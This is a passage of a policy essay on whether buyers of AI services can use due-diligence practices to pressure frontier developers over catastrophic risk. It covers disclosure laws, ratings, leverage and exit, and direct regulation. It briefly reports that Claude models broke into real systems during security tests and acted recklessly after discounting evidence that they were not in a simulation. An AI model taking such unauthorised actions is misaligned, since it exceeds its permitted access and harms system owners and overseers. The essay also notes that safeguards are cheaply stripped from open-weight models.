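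Even an honest disclosure can be wrong at first. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that they were not, and had acted recklessly. It also stressed that the models never tried to hide what they had done, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. METR is to investigate independently, with access to the records and staff. A buyer should give that investigation more weight than either of Anthropic's accounts.

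### No agreed level of acceptable risk

Even with better access, a buyer could not reliably judge whether an AI developer is safe enough. A smelter's auditor may struggle to find out where a sack of ore came from, but whether M23 taxed it is a matter of fact, and a buyer can refuse all ore that the group has taxed. To judge a developer, a buyer would need to know how likely its work is to cause a catastrophe and whether that likelihood is low enough. Nobody can measure the likelihood with any confidence, and no law or standard defines an acceptable level.

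Other dangerous industries have numerical safety targets. Aviation regulators expect designers to show that a failure capable of destroying an airliner would occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from component tests and decades of flight records. An AI developer has no comparable record, and its product changes every few months.

The disclosure laws don't set an acceptable level of risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than mass death or human extinction, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident. Under the EU code, each developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer that tolerated a one in a thousand chance and another that tolerated one in a million could both satisfy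 the code's procedure. Few developers give a number. The Future of Life Institute found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and its panel asks Anthropic, which has the highest grade for its framework, to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

Without a common limit, an auditor can mainly check whether a developer follows its own policy. This is useful because a company that breaks its own rules probably should not be trusted with a dangerous technology, but a developer can follow its policy and still be unsafe. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider further safeguards". The second can pass an audit much more easily, however dangerous its model is.

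A developer can also change its policy and then comply fully with the new version. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, so a buyer can at least compare the versions.

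A developer can also fall short on compliance while its models pose little danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. An insurer would have marked Anthropic down if it scored only compliance, but not if it scored only present danger.

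### How ratings can reward paperwork

Documents are easier to grade than conduct, so any rating based on published evidence will favour companies that write a lot down. Ten of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern information sharing, more than in any other domain. The five companies that answered its survey also received the five highest overall grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but the answers also gave the panel evidence it lacked for the other four companies, and companies earned credit on one indicator for taking part.

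Openness is valuable because outsiders need information to check a developer's safety. But a developer should not be able to raise its grade just by hiring people to write policies.

If buyers took points off for every disclosed incident, they would discourage developers from looking for them. Anthropic found its four break-ins because it searched its records, and a developer that never searched would have none to report. The insurer would do better to ask each developer whether it has carried out a similar review, how many records it covered and who checked the result. Anthropic encouraged other developers in July to conduct such reviews, so it is fair to ask all of them.

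### Choosing between developers

A buyer can sometimes choose between AI developers without an absolute standard of safety. An insurer comparing two suppliers, for example, only needs to know which is safer. Similarly, a customer can prefer the haulage firm with better brakes even though nobody can state the correct number of accidents for such a firm. The Future of Life Institute (2026) intends its grades to be used for this kind of comparison, and publishes them to put companies' reputations at stake.

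Some of the differences are large enough to rely on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than all six other companies in every one of the six domains, so an insurer deciding between Google DeepMind and xAI would get the same answer however it weighted the domains. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.38 points, roughly one step on the scale. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts agreed on the order. A sensible buyer would treat those two companies as close and choose between them using its own questions or the outside reviews.

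The panel grades how developers behave, not how dangerous their models are. This limit matters more for catastrophic risk than for most things a company buys. A careless company with a weak model may pose less risk than a careful one with a very powerful model. Anthropic has the best grade, but its model could also break into real systems, and METR found that its research was speeding up. The ranking is therefore most useful for comparing developers whose models can do roughly the same things. If the insurer needs only a simple system to sort its post, a less capable model may be the safer purchase, even from a company with a lower grade.

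## What a buyer can do when a developer falls short

Suppose the insurer's developer has scored 5 out of 12 for how it builds and guards its models, and has not sent the answers it promised. The insurer can keep pressing, buy less, or leave. International guidance recommends pressure first and treats leaving as a last resort. This advice is difficult to apply to AI because one customer has very little power over a frontier developer and, if it leaves, may take its money to a less careful company.

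### From the first letter to the last resort

The OECD's AI guidance suggests responses that range from mild to severe, though it doesn't set a strict order. The insurer should put someone in charge of the problem and raise it with the developer, going to senior managers or the board if necessary. The two companies can then agree on a corrective plan with deadlines and ways to measure progress. For example, the developer might promise that within six months it will let outsiders test its protection against theft.

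The insurer can also ask for contract terms that require prompt notice of serious safety incidents and let it leave without penalty if the developer weakens its safety framework. The OECD recommends contract terms on responsible conduct but doesn't specify these two, so they are extrapolations.

A buyer can also make long contracts and future orders depend on the supplier's conduct. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and make no multiyear commitment, while the company must pay for computing power for years ahead. A promise of three years' orders may therefore be worth more to an AI developer like Anthropic than the size of the fee suggests. But the promise also takes away some of the buyer's freedom to leave, so it should lapse if the developer's score falls.

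A buyer with too little influence over a developer can work with other buyers, for instance by sharing the answers they get from developers. Agreeing to boycott a developer is riskier because competition authorities may treat it as collusion, and the OECD repeatedly reminds companies that joint action must respect competition law. The OECD also suggests approaching regulators and policymakers. An insurer, for example, may achieve more by writing to a regulator than by writing to the developer.

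If none of this works, the insurer can warn the developer, privately or publicly, that it may leave. It can then suspend the relationship while the developer corrects the problem. If the insurer pays by use, it can do this easily by sending its claims letters to another model for a few months.

A buyer's last resort is to stop using a developer permanently. The OECD accepts this when attempts at improvement have failed, when the buyer judges that such attempts cannot succeed, or when the harm is severe enough. Severity alone can therefore justify skipping the earlier steps, and someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could cite it as grounds for leaving every frontier developer at once. Even then, the buyer should first plan its departure, consider what social, environmental and economic harm leaving might do, and consult the people affected.

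### Why the guidance often prefers staying

The OECD advises that staying with a supplier is often better than leaving if the buyer can show improvement or a realistic prospect of it. Part of the reason is that in some trades poor people depend on the buyer, as miners in Congo did before phone makers withdrew. This reason is much weaker for AI. Some data labellers might lose work if many customers left a developer, but its engineers would be unlikely to fall into poverty.

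A second reason is that the buyer may have no alternative supplier. The OECD describes developers of general-purpose AI and makers of computer chips as essential suppliers that are "difficult or impossible to disengage from". It also admits that nobody yet understands the full consequences of ending relationships in this industry.

Most customers of a single developer could probably leave it. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could stop using most of its Chinese AI models almost immediately but would need six months to replace one it had built into a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). These are the company's own estimates, but they suggest that the difficulty depends largely on how the buyer has designed its systems. An insurer can make its threat to leave credible by keeping a second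 model tested and ready. Giving up all frontier models would be much harder than switching between them.

A third reason to stay is that a buyer who leaves can no longer ask the developer for anything, but this is a good reason only if the buyer had some influence to begin with.

When a company cannot leave a supplier, the OECD recommends that it report the situation internally, keep monitoring the supplier (for instance, through a database of what it has learned), and reconsider its decision when circumstances change. The company may also benefit from explaining publicly why it stayed, how this fits its policies, how it is pressing for improvement, and how it will monitor the supplier.

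The insurer's record might state that the developer scored 5 out of 12, that the only other suitable supplier scored 4, and that the board will decide again in June. Without a date, a company can easily keep saying for ten years that it is "engaging" with a supplier. An insurer that could leave the developer but prefers not to should keep the same record, though the OECD gives this advice only to companies that cannot leave.

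### What €10 million is worth to a developer

A buyer's leverage depends partly on its share of the supplier's revenue. Anthropic is a convenient example because it published detailed accounts to prepare for a public share sale. Its revenue for 2025, the latest full year, was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report on the draft prospectus that Dina (2026) summarises in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that pace, it would take in $68 billion a year. The table compares both annual figures with the insurer's yearly fee of €10 million, counting a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

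| Buyers | Share of 2025 revenue ($4.6 billion) | Share at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 ($68 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One insurer ($10 million) | 0.22% | 0.015% |
| A hundred such insurers ($1 billion) | 22% | 1.5% |

The 2025 figures greatly overstate the buyers' power today. At its newer revenue pace, Anthropic earns the equivalent of the insurer's yearly fee about every 80 minutes. If a hundred such insurers had bought nothing in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 44% over the previous quarter instead of 47%.

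The hundred insurers would have had more effect on Anthropic's profits. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The insurers would have paid about $250 million, so their absence could have increased the loss by more than two-fifths if costs had stayed the same. But some costs would have fallen, because a developer needs less computing power when it has fewer customers.

Customers can influence a developer without organising if its rivals compete on what those customers want. Price cuts that came with new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than twice what the hundred insurers would have paid. Developers would probably compete on safety too if enough customers chose on that basis. But customers can see a lower price at once, while finding out whether a developer is safer takes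 a lot of work.

The insurer is already one of the larger customers. Fried reports that 250 customers pay Anthropic at least $10 million a year and nearly 2,000 pay at least $1 million. But the five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5% each, so any one of them probably has more influence than a hundred insurers like this one. According to Dina's summary, the prospectus warns that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending.

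Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies are in a strong position to ask Anthropic questions, but they are also its investors, suppliers of computing power and competitors, so their interest in its safety is mixed with an interest in its growth and in learning its secrets.

The contract is also small for the insurer, at 0.25% of its €4 billion turnover, and paying a safer developer a fifth more would add only €2 million. The insurer can therefore afford to choose its supplier on safety, even though it has little chance of making the supplier change.

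### Where the money goes

If the insurer drops the developer, it still has claims letters to read. It can buy from a rival developer, run a downloaded model, or use less AI.

A buyer that switches to a rival with clearly better safety practices gives its money to a more careful developer. That money also helps the rival train a stronger model, and the developer that lost the contract may rush its next release to win customers back. If the rival is only cheaper or more willing to fill in questionnaires, switching may make matters worse.

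The second option is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers. Many of the best such models are Chinese. American startups and large companies are adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to a congressional investigation covered in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help answer guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, IANS reports. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

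The investigators looked closely at only three companies, none of which had left a developer in protest. Still, the companies' experience suggests that a business will accept a little-known supplier if the price and quality are right. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies driven by cost will "ignore security and safety issues". His claim is sweeping, but the three companies did choose models from an industry in which every developer the Future of Life Institute graded received a D- or an F.

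An insurer that switched to an open-weight model without paying for it would no longer directly fund any developer's next model. Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. But the insurer would also lose its leverage, because a developer with no contract or fee has little reason to answer its questions. The saving may not last either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated jointly with the House committee on China, found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

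Open-weight models also carry a danger because users can strip out their safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that this takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing for the newest model by Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. An American developer judged that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee's Republican chairmen have a reason to stress the threat, since they want Washington to support American alternatives, but safeguards are easy to remove from open-weight models in general. Criminals can download the model whether or not the insurer does, so the insurer adds to the danger only if its business, and that of similar buyers, encourages developers to release more such models.

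A buyer may not know which model it has switched to. Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent programmer recognised the Moonshot model. The committee also cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, then used those answers to copy the models' abilities. An insurer that left an American developer for one of these Chinese models might still be relying on its former supplier's work.

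The insurer's last option is to use less AI. It could keep the model for the hardest letters and give the rest to its staff or to simpler software. No other developer would gain from this directly, but the insurer would pay more in wages and its customers might wait longer. The developer would also have spare capacity to sell. Anthropic could probably have sold it to another customer in the third quarter, when it was buying expensive computing power at short notice, which suggests that demand exceeded its supply.

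When phone makers stopped buying minerals from Congo, Chinese traders kept buying them. Leaving an AI developer can also shift the risk elsewhere. Other customers may take the buyer's place, and because the buyer needs a new supplier, its money may strengthen another developer.

### When leaving lowers the total risk

A simple comparison makes the problem clearer. Suppose that every extra euro of revenue at a developer adds a little to the risk of catastrophe, and that the amount differs between developers. Leaving developer A for developer B lowers the total risk if

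*risk per euro at A × euros A loses > risk per euro at B × euros B gains.*

The effect on risk depends on how much revenue each vendor gains or loses after other customers have reacted. If the insurer withdraws €10 million and A sells €8 million of the freed capacity to new customers who would otherwise have bought no AI, A loses only €2 million. If the insurer moves its spending to B and B's revenue rises by the full €10 million, total risk falls only if a euro at B adds less than a fifth as much risk as a euro at A. Even if a euro at B added half as much risk, the total would rise. If the insurer uses less AI instead, B gains nothing and total risk falls, but only by the risk that €2 million at A would have added.

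Nobody can supply the risk per euro, and it may not even be positive. A careful developer might spend extra revenue on security, while one that is short of money might cut its safety staff before its research. The comparison is still useful because it shows what a buyer would need to find out before claiming that its departure made anyone safer:

- whether other customers would replace its money, and how quickly;
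- what the old developer would cut if its revenue fell;
- how careful the new developer is, and how powerful its models are;
- whether other buyers would follow, or the old developer would change its conduct to keep them.

The last point is the most important for a small customer. A €10 million withdrawal has almost no direct effect, so its value lies in what it leads others to do. An insurer that quietly switches to an equally careless rival has only moved the risk. If it publishes its reasons and names the changes that would bring it back, other customers can make the same demand, and the developer knows how to satisfy them. Leaving is also more likely to help when demand for the developer's models is weak, because the developer cannot easily replace the lost business.

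The insurer may have good reasons to leave even if the total risk stays the same. It might not want to be involved with a company it considers reckless, or it might fear depending on one that regulators could shut down. These reasons concern the insurer's own conduct and interests, so it should not claim on the basis of them that leaving reduces the danger to the public.

### A duty on all large buyers

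An insurer that spends money checking its developer, or pays more for a safer one, bears a cost that its competitors avoid. Supporters of a legal duty can argue that it would impose the same cost on all of them. They can also argue that insurers could then press for the same changes without first agreeing among themselves, which would make trouble with competition law less likely.

Anthropic's revenue figures give this argument some support. Its 250 customers that each pay at least $10 million a year together bring in at least $2.5 billion, or 3.7% of its revenue at the recent pace. Their true share must be far higher, because the five largest customers alone supply about a quarter of revenue. No developer could ignore a demand that all of these customers made together.

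But a duty to investigate doesn't by itself lead buyers to demand the same thing. Each buyer could send its own questionnaire, file the reply and renew its contract. In Bangladesh, the clothing brands had agreed on what the factories must repair and when to stop buying from them. A law for AI buyers would need something similar, such as a published minimum standard and a date after which regulated companies could not sign new contracts with a developer that didn't meet the standard.

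The main objection is that any such law binds buyers in only some countries. Germany's coalition would keep roughly 150 companies under the country's supply-chain act. Even if each paid Anthropic €10 million a year, together they would provide only 2.2% of its revenue at the recent pace. Anthropic could refuse their demands and sell to everyone else.

Two features of the AI market weaken this objection. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell enough in the EU to fall under its directive. A law with the same reach that clearly covered development risk could therefore bind all three, and their marketplaces carry nearly half of Anthropic's sales. Safer development is also hard to confine to one group of customers. A smelter can process clean ore for American brands and smuggled ore for others, but a developer that secures a model against theft for its European customers has secured it for all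 of them. The developer could still keep the model off the European market, and stricter requirements or lower European revenue would give it more reason to do so.

### Customers who want fewer safeguards

Large customers can also use their power to weaken a developer's safeguards. The clearest documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply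 chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Hegseth also tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which would have added their leverage to his own. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked that order in August and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. But in September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that safety restrictions might cause a model to shut down during a military operation. Morse expects the full appeals court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

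The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how a customer may use the model, not how carefully Anthropic trains or guards its models, but it shows how little even a very powerful buyer may achieve. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the blacklisting, and it still has not removed the two restrictions. An insurer with a €10 million contract is unlikely to force a change that a developer is determined to resist, and would do better to concentrate on changes the developer is already somewhat inclined to make.

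A due diligence law could forbid companies from pressing their suppliers for weaker safeguards or earlier releases. But the laws described here apply only to companies, so a defence ministry could still press for either.

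## Why catastrophic risk strains the model

Forced labour investigators can usually find a victim, an employer who broke a rule, and some way to make amends. Due diligence laws assume that companies can too. A buyer worried about catastrophic risk from AI may find none of these before a disaster, and afterwards it would be too late. Each difficulty has a partial answer, but together they favour rules that bind developers directly, with buyers in a supporting role.

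### Ranking an unlikely disaster

Human extinction would score highest on every measure of severity that the United Nations' Guiding Principles and the OECD use, but the two differ on how much likelihood should count. Under Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms, or those that would become irreparable if it delayed. The principle doesn't mention likelihood. The OECD ranks risks by severity and likelihood together but gives no formula for combining them.

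Suppose the insurer can afford only one new safety programme this year. It could reduce wrongful refusals of claims, which are almost certain to happen but can be corrected later by paying, or it could investigate its AI developer for catastrophic risk. To compare risks, many companies score the severity and likelihood of each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Rank by severity first | Rank by the product |
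|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 2 | 5 | 10 | Second | First |
| Catastrophe | 5 | 1 | 5 | First | Second |

The two rules give opposite answers partly because the scoring scale treats a catastrophe as only two and a half times as bad as some refused claims. Suppose instead that the insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, and that each refusal does a thousandth as much harm as a death. Together, the refusals do as much harm as one death a year. A catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Multiplying now also ranks the catastrophe first, and would do so at any yearly chance above one in 100 million.

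Some well-known forecasts are far above that threshold. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the forecasters. Even the lower figure is roughly one in 20,000 a year. These forecasts are opinions about something that has never happened, and a sceptic like LeCun could still put the chance below the threshold.

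Spending money on the larger danger does not always do more good. If the insurer's programme halved wrongful refusals, it would prevent the equivalent of half a death a year. To do as much good, its investigation of the developer would have to cut a one-in-a-million yearly risk by 0.5%. A customer that provides about 0.015% of a developer's revenue is unlikely to manage this alone. But if the yearly risk were one in 20,000, a cut of 0.01% would be enough. The disputed likelihood may therefore matter more for deciding whether a small customer's effort is worthwhile than for the ranking.

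In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating disaster as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If he is right, the insurer may learn more from a developer's conduct than from a forecast.

Under the EU directive, a buyer might drop catastrophic risk before it ranks any harms. After the first scoping step, a company has to assess only the "most likely and severe" harms, according to *Omnibus I*, the law firm Clifford Chance's summary of the 2026 amendments, so a severe but improbable harm could be left out. Still, reading a shared report on a developer would take the insurer so little work that it would not have to neglect another risk.

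### Nobody in particular to consult

Due diligence relies on the people at risk to tell a company what it has missed. The OECD asks companies to consult these people before major decisions and to make special efforts to reach the most vulnerable. A phone maker can talk to miners from Rubaya, or at least to a charity that knows them. Catastrophic risk falls on nearly everyone, including people not yet born, so no group has a special claim to speak for the rest.

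Complaints procedures have a similar problem. The EU directive lets anyone file a complaint if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a harm might affect them. A catastrophe could affect anyone on Earth, but hardly anyone can see what happens inside an AI developer.

When developers can't consult people directly, the OECD suggests that they consult independent experts, trade unions or campaign groups instead. An AI buyer could do the same, but this would work less well than it would for a mine. A miners' union knows what its members suffer, but experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about whether the danger is real, so a buyer could pick the expert whose answer suits it.

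The developer's own employees would make better witnesses, since they may notice a skipped safety test, just as miners may notice an armed group at their mine. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors, but not if they tell a customer. A worried engineer therefore has more reason to call a regulator than the insurer's complaints line.

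Unlike the war in Congo, which does not threaten a phone maker's directors, an AI catastrophe could kill the insurer's directors, staff and policyholders. Self-interest may still be too weak to replace a legal duty. Suppose the insurer is worth €5 billion and the yearly chance of a catastrophe that destroys it is one in 20,000. Its owners' average loss is then €250,000 a year, far less than they would lose by giving up a system that saves €5 million in wages.

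Giving up an AI system would do little to protect an insurer from a catastrophe, because the disaster would reach it whichever developer it paid. Each buyer therefore has a reason to leave precautions to others, which strengthens the case for a duty on all buyers, provided that the duty lowers the risk.

### Nothing to repair afterwards

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can remedy the harm by paying the claim. After a global catastrophe, there might be no court to hear a lawsuit and no company to pay damages. Even a smaller disaster could cost more than the developer's total assets, so the threat of damages would deter the developer less than it should.

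Amodei argues that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability is not enough, so the law also needs safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

When harm can't be repaired, due diligence has to rely almost entirely on prevention. The official standards allow for this, because they treat irreparable harm as more severe. It fits less well with how companies usually carry out due diligence, which is by improving a little each year. A clothing brand that finds illegal overtime at a factory can correct some of it, check again and learn from its failures, because the factory and most of its workers are still there. A developer that loses control of a model might not get a second attempt.

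Buyers can still learn from smaller failures. The break-ins by Claude models during security tests did limited damage but exposed a serious fault, so a buyer can reasonably ask what the developer changed afterwards. Governments can also require developers to secure money for damages in advance, as many do by making nuclear power station operators hold accident insurance. Such cover would help the victims of a limited disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals.

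### No treaty that sets a limit

A buyer that discovers forced labour does not have to work out whether it is wrong, because governments agreed to suppress it in a 1930 International Labour Organization convention that most countries have ratified. The German act and the EU directive build on treaties like this one, so a company can show a supplier which rule it has broken.

No treaty limits how much catastrophic risk a developer may create. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, requires governments that join it to have measures for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no maximum. Auditors also lack a common standard. A buyer that objects to a developer's safety decisions may therefore have little to cite except its own opinion.

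The minerals trade shows that a treaty isn't essential. No treaty specifically bans buying ore that an armed group has taxed, but the US Congress created the category "DRC conflict free" by statute, and the SEC accepted an OECD procedure for checking it. A parliament could likewise decide what evidence of safety a developer must produce, even if nobody can agree on an acceptable probability of disaster.

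Some legislatures have started to do this. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington. A breach of one of these laws would give a buyer firmer grounds for complaint than a general worry about AI. But a developer could obey all three and still take a risk that most people would reject.

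### A race with no single culprit

Due diligence usually traces harm to a business partner's misconduct, which the buyer then asks the partner to stop. Catastrophic risk may instead come from a race in which each developer wants to test longer but fears that a rival will release first. Amodei warned in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) opposes giving Amodei a leading part in setting the rules, but agrees with him about the race and points out that Anthropic is winning it.

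Partial success also helps less with catastrophic risk than with conflict minerals. If the buyers of half of Rubaya's coltan left and nobody replaced them, M23 would lose about half its income from that coltan. If half of all frontier developers became careful, one careless developer could still cause a global disaster. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A buyer that persuades its own supplier to behave better does not reduce the risk from other developers.

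A single developer that slows down may also gain the world very little time. Anthropic says it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and its work on alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effect of a six-week delay of this kind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, but cautions that the group's model probably understates this effect a little. The company's other research would continue in the meantime. An ordinary customer is unlikely to win a bigger concession than this one, which Anthropic offered unprompted.

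Amodei believes competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers. The insurer could copy this at almost no cost by telling the losing bidder which safety practice decided the contract.

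The evidence for this effect is an executive's account of his own company. Amodei concedes that the effect is strongest when the careful company leads the field, and that its lead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz objects that rivals end up racing towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and he considers the practices that Anthropic treats as the "top" woefully inadequate.

### The climate duty that the EU deleted

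Climate change is the closest precedent in these laws for catastrophic risk. Its causes and victims are spread across the world, and no single company's emissions produce a particular flood. European legislators therefore addressed it through a duty separate from the ordinary steps of due diligence. The 2024 version of the EU directive required companies to "adopt and put into effect" a plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy.

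Each company had to make its best efforts to align its business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, the goal of the Paris Agreement. Its plan had to set targets for 2030 and every five years after that until 2050, and explain what steps it would take to meet them and how much investment they would require. Where appropriate, the targets had to cover suppliers' emissions as well as the company's own. These duties applied even if nobody had identified a victim or proved that a supplier had broken a rule.

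The EU deleted this duty in February 2026, years before it would have applied to anyone. Clifford Chance explains that a company covered by a separate EU law on sustainability reporting no longer has to have a climate plan, but must still describe any plan it has.

The deleted duty shows that legislators can write an obligation for a diffuse, global harm alongside due diligence requirements. In that case, however, they had an agreed goal and a unit of measurement. A company can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide its steel supplier emits on its behalf, but an insurer cannot calculate its share of an AI developer's catastrophic risk. No treaty gives the insurer a target either.

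Carbon emissions can be measured in tonnes, yet a court still found it hard to set a limit for one company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. The appeal court held that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which a particular company must cut them. It also doubted that selling less fuel would help if other companies sold the fuel instead. Milieudefensie, the campaign group that had sued Shell, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. A judge asked to limit one AI developer's risk would face both problems and would also have no figures for the risk.

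The political lesson is less clear. A duty that stands apart from the rest of a law is easy to remove, and few people have a personal reason to defend one whose benefits are spread across the whole world. But the same amendments removed the common rule on civil liability, which would have helped identifiable victims. Clifford Chance notes that a new coalition of conservative and right-wing parties had shaped the European Parliament's position. The climate duty may have been removed mainly because those parties wanted less regulation in general.

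The EU also kept its emissions trading system, its most important direct control on industrial emissions. The system caps total emissions from power stations, heavy industry and some transport, and operators must hand over a permit for each tonne they emit. The cap limits emissions whether or not the factories' customers ask about them.

### How Europe supervises banks' technology suppliers

Financial regulation already combines buyers' duties with direct supervision. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, aims to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. An insurer must examine a technology supplier before signing a contract, keep a register of all such contracts, and secure the right to end them. If a service supports critical work, the insurer also needs the right to inspect the supplier.

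Supervisors deal directly with the suppliers on which the financial system depends most. To identify these suppliers, they must consider under the law how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical work, and whether they could replace it. In November 2025 supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, according to *DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that each critical supplier has a "Lead Overseer" from one of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets.

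The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. It can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information, but it cannot force the supplier to follow a recommendation. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Authorities can therefore enforce recommendations through the customers' contracts, without the customers having to agree on a boycott.

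První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) says more cautiously that the law "could eventually" reach them. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the French central bank, told the conference that outside suppliers were directly or indirectly involved in 60% of the serious incidents reported to supervisors in France.

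Supervisors can also compare the registers and notice that hundreds of firms depend on the same model, a danger that no single bank can see from its own contracts. European Central Bank research found that shared AI suppliers could expose financial firms to common risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

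DORA's structure is more useful for catastrophic risk than its content. An overseer would ask whether a developer's service might fail, whether attackers could reach customers' data, and how quickly banks could switch. Some defences that protect this data may also make a model harder to steal. But a developer could satisfy the overseer completely while training a model that helps people make biological weapons.

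DORA's reach outside Europe is also uncertain. Financial firms may keep using a critical supplier from a non-EU country only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over American cloud companies could still be limited. A frontier developer would probably train its models in the United States and send its European subsidiary only the finished service.

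### Rules for the developers themselves

Amodei's November essay outlines a US law that would address development directly. Stanton and Lifland quote its five elements:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
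3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before helping to build its successors.
5. Further rules would moderate the pace at which capabilities advance across the industry.

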